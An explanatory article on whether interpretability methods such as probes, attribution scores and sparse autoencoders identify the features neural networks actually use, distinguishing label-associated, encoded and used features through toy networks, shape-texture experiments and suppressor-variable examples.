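# Do interpretability methods find the features a neural network uses to group inputs into concepts?

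## What it means for a network to group inputs by a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Networks that sort photographs, translate text or run chatbots all treat some inputs as alike and others as different. For example, a network might give one label to a thousand pictures of shoes and another to a thousand pictures of sweaters. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not choose which characteristics of the pictures the network uses to sort them, and they cannot look these up in the code.

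Interpretability research tries to find the features a network uses to group inputs. Attribution methods score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Concept vectors link a named property, such as "striped", to a pattern inside the network. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that break such patterns into simpler parts without labels. Some researchers measure how similar a network's internal states are for different inputs. Others change something inside the network and observe the effect on the output. Researchers often describe the features they find as "relevant" to a decision, but this word conflates three claims that need different evidence.

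### Activations, feature directions and readout

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes each neuron as a weighted sum followed by a fixed function. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and applies the function to the total to produce its output. A layer's outputs for one input form a list of numbers called the layer's activation. A layer of 500 neurons gives a list of 500 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a 500-dimensional space called the activation space.

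The readout is the step that turns an activation into the network's output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies about the smallest network that has both a hidden activation and a readout. The weights W₁ turn the input x into the hidden activation h = W₁x ("hidden" because it lies between input and output). The readout weights W₂ then turn h into the output W₂h. If the readout weight on some number in h is zero, that number can take any value without changing the output.

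A feature is a characteristic of inputs, such as shape or colour, that a network may encode or use. The simplest account of how a feature shows up in an activation gives it a direction. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt, the activation is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here f₁ is the value of the first feature for this input (for example, how red it is), and w₁ is its feature direction, a fixed list of numbers that is multiplied by f₁ in the sum. Real networks fit this picture only partly, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Simple linear methods can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change behaviour in the expected way, but researchers have found features that do not lie along any single direction.

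The word "feature" has several meanings, which can confuse newcomers. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that influential papers use it both for things in the picture, such as a dog's head, and for things in the network, such as a neuron that responds to dogs' heads. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things in the network that "feature" can mean, including single neurons, directions and components of circuits. Barez and colleagues also include influence on behaviour in their definition of a feature. That definition is a problem for the present question, because a characteristic that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output would not count as a feature, and one could no longer ask whether the network uses it.

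### Three small networks

Suppose every input has a shape s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and a colour c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The task is to report the shape. Three networks each have two hidden numbers. In each network, the readout picks one of these numbers, and its sign is the answer.

| Network | Hidden activation | Number read | What the answer follows | Encodes | Uses |
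|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (s, 0) | first | shape | shape | shape |
| B | (s, 3c) | first | shape | shape and colour | shape |
| C | (s, 3c) | second | colour | shape and colour | colour |

Given a red circle, network A produces (−1, 0) and network B produces (−1, 3). Both use the first value, −1, and output "circle". Network C also produces (−1, 3), but it uses the second value, 3, and outputs "square".

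Networks A and B give the same answer for every input, so we can't distinguish them by their answers alone. Networks B and C have identical activations on every input, so no analysis of activations alone, including a similarity score, can distinguish them.

This does not depend on the example's small size. Braun and colleagues proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden activations, and different functions with the same hidden activations. Their equations describe every pair of weight sets that solves a given task perfectly. Parts of the input that don't affect the task can enter the hidden layer almost freely, provided that the readout can ignore them or cancel them out. Colour can enter network B's hidden layer just as freely. Braun and colleagues even chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items traced the outline of an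 elephant while the outputs stayed correct. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. Networks that agree on a task must both preserve the information the task needs, but they may discard different parts of the rest.

The factor of 3 in network B makes "grouping" ambiguous. Two inputs that differ only in colour lie 6 apart in B's activation space, while two that differ only in shape lie 2 apart. B therefore groups inputs by colour if grouping means giving them nearby activations, but by shape if it means giving them the same answer.

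### Label-associated, encoded, used

A feature is *label-associated* if it is statistically dependent on the correct answer in the data. This depends only on the data, so one can establish it without a network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who use attribution scores usually take a high score to imply that the feature is label-associated.

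A feature is *encoded* if one can read its value from the activations, whether or not the output depends on it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the feature from activations. The result depends on the kind of probe. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden number stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as their difference, f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe explains exactly half of the variance of each feature. A probe that can also set negative numbers to zero recovers both features except when they occur together, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. The failure of a linear probe is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that a feature is absent.

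A feature is *used* if changing it inside the network, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. If we change the second hidden number from 3 to −3, network B's answer stays the same and network C's flips.

A network can use a feature only if it encodes that feature. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) derives this from a basic theorem of information theory, which says that later processing cannot restore information lost at an earlier step. But a network can encode a feature without using it, as network B does with colour and network C does with shape. Network C is perhaps the more instructive case, because the task calls for shape and the activations encode it, yet the readout does not use it. Something close to this happens in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy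 of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map acts on the information about the streets, but none of their behaviour depends on the information about the ink.

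Networks encode a good deal of information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. For one of the networks, a probe then distinguished past from present with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent after training on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of this tense information came from word representations learned in earlier training. In a related experiment that started from random word representations, accuracy fell to 61.4 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

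The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that reveal a word's parent category also control the model's word predictions. They did both fairly well in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they often revealed the category while controlling predictions only weakly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single probe that reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into components, then ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Twelve components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27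 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When the experiment was run over five resamplings of the data, the gap narrowed to 10.5 percent for components high on both lists against 5.9 percent for those high only on probe alignment, so the latter still had a weak effect on the answers.

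A network can also fail to encode a feature that is associated with the label. Suppose that 90 percent of the squares in the data are red and 90 percent of the circles are blue. Colour is now associated with the label, but network A still discards it. A probe on A's activations would nevertheless predict colour correctly 90 percent of the time by using shape. It would fail on every blue square and red circle, which would show that it relies on shape. A test of whether a network encodes colour should therefore use inputs where colour varies independently of shape.

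In the same data, colour is associated with the label, but neither A nor B uses it. If colours are instead random, C uses a feature unrelated to the right answer and is right half the time. Haufe and colleagues show that a good network can also use such a feature. Suppose a network receives two numbers, X₂ and X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the correct answer and X₂ is independent of it. The sum of the two is exactly Y, so the best linear rule gives them equal weight, although X₂ alone does not help predict Y. X₂ is called a suppressor because it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable. Age can be a suppressor in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model corrects for age.

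Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using" a feature. If X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it, and the output stays the same. The definition above still gives an answer, because it holds X₁ fixed, and any change in X₂ then shifts the output by the same amount. But their objection does show that whether a feature counts as used depends on what one holds fixed, so a claim about use is incomplete until it specifies that.

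### Four kinds of feature a classifier could rely on

Real images have more than two characteristics, and several of them may predict the label at once. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes and sorts the features it could rely on into four kinds:

- Definitional features, which make the object what it is, such as its shape.
- Likely cues that people use as well, such as the pleats of a sweater or a shoe's laces.
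- Likely cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters.
- Spurious features, which predict the label only in the dataset at hand, for instance a colour, a fabric or a background.

He concludes that networks may use all four, though the evidence is uneven. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which would hardly work if every feature were spurious. Tests with concept vectors suggest that one image classifier uses colours such as red to recognise fire engines, as people do. Another classifier relied on a spurious feature, the snow in the background, to tell huskies from wolves. Cues that people do not use are harder to identify. Noise too faint for a person to see can change a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon", so the network must be responding to something that people are not.

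Texture is the feature usually proposed, and researchers still dispute how much image networks rely on it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that a standard image network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was suppressed and 83 percent when the overall shape was broken up. These results give little sign of a strong reliance on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that such losses in accuracy also depend on how much useful information each alteration removes. When the two alterations were matched for the amount of useful information removed, measured reliance on texture was stronger than reliance on shape.

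All four kinds of feature are associated with the label in the training data, or training would have little reason to favour them. They differ in whether people would recognise them and in whether the association would hold in other data. Ordinary testing reveals neither difference, because the test images normally come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels or location, would therefore classify both these pictures and new ones of the same sort correctly. A small network trained on the set did very well on new pictures of the same sort but fell to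 random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, so it had learned location. Location separates the classes only when height and side are combined, so a search for single features associated with the label could miss the rule.

Network C scores 90 percent when 90 percent of squares are red and 90 percent of circles are blue. When all squares are red and all circles are blue, it scores 100 percent, the same as networks A and B. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the general situation in which models of comparable accuracy use different features to give the same answer to the same input.

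### What would count as finding the features

A method that claims to find the features behind a grouping must identify the right features, leave out irrelevant ones and provide evidence that the network uses them. For the three small networks, the correct answers are shape for A, shape for B and colour for C. A method that lists whatever the activations contain will fail on B, while one that returns what the task ought to depend on will fail on C. The second mistake is more tempting because anyone would expect the answer to be shape. A method that looks only at activations must return the same answer for B and C, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

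Philosophers of representation have proposed similar requirements. Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the component carry information about the concept and that the network use this information. Harding adds that the component must be able to misrepresent, for example by standing for "red" when the input is blue.

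Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first requires that some reader predict the feature better with the activations than without them. The second requires that a stated type of reader read the feature accurately, and the third requires recovering the feature's direction. The fourth requires a substitute for the activations that preserves the network's behaviour. The fifth requires an intervention on the feature that changes behaviour by the claimed route, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the outcome of changes nobody used in building it. The levels need not be met in order. A researcher can recover a direction exactly and still not know what the network does with it.

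A successful intervention also does not prove that the list of features is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models, where researchers found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. But the model may represent refusal in other places and forms too, which a test of one direction would not reveal.

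## What networks encode when the relevant feature is known

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a large photograph classifier or language model uses, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the data themselves. If they draw every image, they know the value of each feature and choose which feature the label depends on.

### Before and after training

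Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a dataset called Trifeature. Each of its 100,000 images shows one of ten shapes at a random angle and position, in one of ten colours and filled with one of ten textures. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by one of these features while the other two varied independently of it. The test images used values of the irrelevant features that were left out of the training images. For example, a network trained to classify colour was tested on shapes it had not seen in training.

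They then froze the network's weights and trained linear probes to predict all three features from its upper layers. Each probe chose among seven values, so random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

Untrained networks with random weights already encoded colour, shape and texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns). They decoded shape less well and texture least well, but both clearly above chance. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small one more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent by chance. Probes can do this because a random weighted sum of pixels still depends on the pixels, so it carries information they can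 use.

Training made the feature that the network had to report easier for probes to decode, unless they already decoded it perfectly in the untrained network. Irrelevant features became harder to decode, though probes still did so with above-chance accuracy. Probes decoded these features best in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and less well in later layers, so how much irrelevant information a probe finds depends partly on which layer it is applied to.

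*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a more extreme case in a network that designs molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every chemical property tested. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, but the probes did not detect what training had changed.

### When two features predict the label

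In the first version of Trifeature, only one feature was associated with the label. Hermann and Lampinen also made training sets in which two features always went together, so that a network could use either one to predict the label.

When two features both predicted the label, probes could decode one from the networks more accurately than the other. With shape and colour, they decoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. With shape and texture, they decoded shape more accurately. The order was the same in the untrained networks, where colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In some layers, training made the less decodable feature even harder to decode, although it predicted the label perfectly.

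They also varied how often a second feature matched the relevant one. Trained networks generally encoded the second feature as strongly as untrained networks did or less strongly, and the difference was similar at most strengths of association. Trained networks encoded it slightly more strongly only when the two features matched 90 percent of the time. A feature's association with the label is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a network encodes it.

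Those results concern what networks encode, but in the same year Shah and colleagues tested which features networks use, in an experiment described by *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Each image paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph with another did not change them, and larger networks behaved the same way. The 2026 paper does report finding attention to the photographs when it treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features, so relying only on the digit may not be inevitable.

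Networks may even use the less predictive of two features. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard one, the XOR of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR is hard because neither digit alone predicts it, so a network must combine them in a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50 to 100 percent. To measure how much each network used a feature, they tested it on data where only that feature still predicted the label.

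When the easy feature matched the label 80 percent of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, which predicted the label better. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes recovered single digits from either half of the input with about 80 percent accuracy even when that half's feature was useless, so the networks had kept much of the information needed to compute XOR without computing it.

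These networks learned from only 256 examples, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data is decisive. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per example to correct its imperfect predictions, so for N examples the total is

L + N·D

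A hard but accurate rule has a larger L and a smaller D. It gives the shorter total description length once N exceeds (L_hard − L_easy) / (D_easy − D_hard). In the binary task, each label takes about 0.72 bits to encode under a rule that is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.47 bits under one that is right 90 percent of the time. Over 256 examples the more accurate rule saves about 65 bits, so it gives the shorter total only if its own description is less than 65 bits longer. With ten times the data, that limit rises to about 650 bits.

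Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to report whether a coloured handwritten digit was below or above five. Colour was an easy clue but less reliable than shape. As the training set grew, networks moved from colour to shape. Across variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The shift was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a jump because it compares only rules that share no features. More data did not always help. In another version, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the label well but took many examples to memorise. With enough data, networks moved from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which would fail in a new setting.

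### Equal use, unequal strength

In all these experiments, the features competed to predict one label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested whether a network encodes an easy and a hard feature about equally when it has a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. After training, the network predicted both perfectly on new inputs.

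To measure the strength of a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature's value with a linear regression and calculated how much of the variance this explained:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activations)

Network B from the previous section, whose activation was (s, 3c), uses only shape, but colour explains 90 percent of the variance in its activation and shape 10 percent. B is a constructed example, but training produces similar imbalances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last hidden layer of a trained network, an easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and a hard feature about 5 percent.

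The hard feature was no less important to the outputs than the easy one. In the 2024 experiments, moving the activations along either feature's direction could flip all of the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, because its two values lay closer together in activation space.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

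The rest has to do with how many ways there are to compute a nonlinear feature. A network can compute the XOR of two digits, X and Y, with two hidden numbers in at least two ways:

| X | Y | XOR | First design: (X or Y, X and Y) | Second design: (only X, only Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

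The readout subtracts the second number from the first in one design and adds them in the other. Both designs always give the right answer, but the first separates the inputs 00 and 11, which have the same answer, and merges 01 with 10. The second does the opposite. Each discards information that the other keeps, so no invertible transformation maps one design's activations to the other's.

If all four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either design, even though these networks compute nothing else. The other two thirds reflects which inputs led to the answer. By contrast, an input digit explains all the variance of a hidden number that copies it. A large network can also mix several designs, which spreads the hard feature's variance even more thinly.

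Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by crediting the hard feature with all variance explained by any pattern of its four input digits. That correction alone left a large gap. Combining it with training on the hard feature first removed the gap, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

This arguably makes the "bias" partly a result of how variance is counted, since the missing variance was contributing to the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues accept in *Representation biases* that the differences in activations reflect real differences in computation, but they are concerned about the inferences people draw. The correction requires knowing in advance which inputs the hard feature depends on, which a researcher looking for unknown features doesn't know.

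Difficulty is only one of several influences on how much variance a feature explains. In the 2024 experiments, features present in 10 percent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the model output earlier in its sequence explained more variance. Easier features did not always explain more variance than harder ones. In ResNets that output the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape explained the most variance, although the networks learned colour first. When one common training method was combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, hard features explained slightly more variance than easy ones. No fixed correction for easy features would therefore recover their true importance.

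### Setting shape against texture

Researchers can edit photographs, even though they can't choose which features predict the labels in a large collection of them. The best-known test of this kind is the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and CNNs (convolutional neural networks) are image networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues had first tried silhouettes and outlines, which contain little texture. CNNs did badly on these, but perhaps only because such drawings look so unlike photographs.

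They then used a technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to networks. The score counts only answers that match one of the two objects:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose shape over texture in 95.9 percent of the counted cases. ResNet-50 did so in only 22.1 percent, and the three other networks also chose texture more often than shape. Much of this difference came from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for classifying them, its shape bias rose to 81 percent.

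Later work found several problems with the images and the score. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that the "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object. The buttons people clicked also showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to classify by shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent, so the score describes only 25 percent of their answers. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that identifies 8 percent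 of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent.

### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* weakens one feature in ordinary photographs, rather than making features compete, and measures how much accuracy remains. A filter smooths away fine surface detail, conversion to grey removes colour, and cutting the image into squares and shuffling them disrupts shape. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up local parts such as an ear or a wheel.

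This test produced the mild losses for texture and overall shape reported in the previous section. The large loss came from breaking up local shape, which left a standard ResNet-50 with 28 percent of its original accuracy, while people kept 76 percent of theirs. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62 percent, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

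But the alterations are not equally strong. By the study's own measures, smoothing left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape. This biases the comparison toward finding that shape matters more, as in the earlier objection about unequal losses of information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which explain part of the loss in accuracy but clearly not all of it. In a control with an 8×8 grid, drawing the edges on an otherwise intact image reduced the standard network to 54 percent of its accuracy, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7 percent.

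The two designs can disagree even when both work perfectly, because they measure different things. Imagine a network that decides between two classes from the sign of

0.6 × texture + 0.4 × shape

where each feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If the features conflict, texture always wins, so the cue-conflict test reports a texture bias of 100 percent. If we remove texture by setting it to 0, shape alone still gives the right answer every time, so the suppression test reports no loss at all. The network uses both features. The conflict test shows which one prevails when they disagree, and the suppression test shows whether the network can manage without one of them.

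Kim and colleagues measured what a network can recognise from one feature alone. They made separate images of nearly pure shape and nearly pure texture, and recorded how high the network ranked the correct label among all labels. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This casts doubt on the claim that ImageNet networks are inherently biased towards texture, but a network's ability to recognise a pure texture doesn't show how much it relies on texture in an ordinary photograph.

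### Why strong signals mislead

Many methods of analysis favour whatever varies most in the activations. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions with the largest variance. In Lampinen and colleagues' network with an easy and a hard feature, a plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one. When they kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature exceeded chance only when they kept at least four components. They warn that sparse autoencoders may also miss low-variance features, because training penalises errors in reconstructing the activations and these features contribute little to that error.

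Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. That network has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them, and most variation in the other dimensions is irrelevant to its answers.

How easily a feature can be read from a network is no better a sign of its importance, as the untrained networks show. In the language model described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the components that mattered only to the truthfulness probe mainly affected the probe's own output.

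A system can also use a feature that is hard to read. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step uses the hidden values, but the scheme is designed to stop anyone from reading them. Such calculations are slow, and nothing suggests that training leads networks to anything so extreme.

Interventions can confirm that a candidate feature matters, but researchers usually pick their candidates with the same tools that favour strong signals. *Representation biases* compares this to searching under a streetlight. It recommends starting from a full account of what the system does and checking which parts of that behaviour the known features explain. In the network with two outputs, this would quickly show that something else controls the second output, because changing the strong, easy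 feature would leave that output unchanged.

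## Scoring input features, and why irrelevant ones receive credit

The probes in the previous section detect a feature that the researcher has already named. Attribution methods instead start from a prediction and score how much each part of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a column in a table, contributed to it. They are appealing partly because they don't need labelled concepts.

### Three ways to score an input

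The simplest score is the gradient. It is the rate at which the output f changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed:

gradient score of xⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

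Integrated Gradients score of xⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average gradient is ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. One starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

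Shapley score of xⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes j. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The factorial term is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people use an approximation called SHAP.

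These methods can disagree even on a simple function. For x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient scores are (2, 1), the Integrated Gradients scores are (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley scores are (1/2, 1/2). Each set of scores is correct by its own method's definition. The Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores each add up to 1, the difference between the function's output at the input and at the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness.

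### An input that helps without predicting

Suppose one sensor records a signal s mixed with a disturbance d, and another records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The signal and the disturbance are independent, and the task is to report s. The model f = x₁ − x₂ does this perfectly. Here x₂ is a suppressor, like age in the earlier blood-pressure example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this example and describes a medical counterpart, in which a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also use a noise probe in an unaffected region.

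The gradient scores are the model's weights, (1, −1), so the two inputs look equally important. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (3, −2), so the suppressor's score is twice the size of the output.

In 2014 Haufe and others proposed a different score for linear models of brain recordings, the activation pattern. (Despite the name, it describes inputs here, not a hidden layer.) It is the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the output's variance:

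aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f)

The output is s, so the covariances are

Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s)
Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(d, s) = 0

Dividing both covariances by Var(f) = Var(s) gives the pattern (1, 0). With weights of 1 and −1, the covariance of the suppressor x₂ with f is 1 × Cov(x₂, x₁) − 1 × Var(x₂), which is zero because both terms equal Var(d). This cancellation can't be seen from the weights alone, because it depends on how the inputs vary together in the data.

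Researchers call the weights a filter because they describe how to extract the signal from the inputs. An engineer deciding which sensor can be unplugged needs the filter, which shows that without x₂ the output would be s + d. A doctor trying to locate seizure activity needs the pattern, which describes how the inputs vary with the output. When the output is one unit higher, on average x₁ is also one unit higher and x₂ is no different.

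But the pattern can give full credit to an input the model doesn't use, so it doesn't measure use. Suppose a third sensor records s perfectly and the model doesn't use it. The sensor's weight is 0, but its covariance with the output is Var(s), so its pattern score is 1. The filter errs differently, by giving credit to an input that is not associated with the label.

### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

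By the definition of use given earlier, the model does use x₂, so crediting it is wrong only if "important" means label-associated.

Haufe and colleagues reply that this is how people usually read the scores. They say a method has the "statistical association property" if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the target. In their view, nobody can safely use scores from a method without this property to check a model against medical knowledge, find new risk factors or choose interventions. For example, changing a suppressor may change the model's prediction but can't affect the disease.

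In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* ("XAI" means explainable AI), Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) accept that scoring features by their influence on the output may help with debugging. But they point out that x₁ and x₂ are correlated, so changing x₂ alone creates inputs unlike any in the data. This limits what the test can show about the model's behaviour in normal use.

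This distinction matters in audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input. In the sensor example, suppose d is a difference in test scores that is linked to sex but not to ability. The full model's output, s, is independent of d. If an auditor saw that x₂ received credit and had x₂ removed, the output would become s + d, introducing the bias the audit was meant to prevent.

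The credit is therefore correct as evidence of what the model uses, but a false positive as evidence of what distinguishes the classes. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are associated with the label and also score highly on a conventional method. In the three-sensor example, only x₁ meets both conditions.

### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores of many methods for a more general version of the two-sensor problem. Each input has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model has weights in the proportion

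1 : −c·s₁/s₂

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative input. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all credit the suppressor. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input and uses that model's weights as scores. The pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero. So do some methods based on the network's average output over real examples that share a value of the feature.

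Accounting for correlations does not always solve the problem. One version of Shapley values fills in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones. If s and d in the sensor example follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, this version gives (1.25, −0.25) instead of (3, −2). The suppressor's credit shrinks but doesn't vanish, because x₂ carries information about s once x₁ is known.

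The same study found that a common check on attribution methods has this bias too. The check deletes the features with high scores and measures how much worse the model performs. Deleting x₂ makes the model perform worse, so a method that credits x₂ passes the check.

### Benchmarks with known answers

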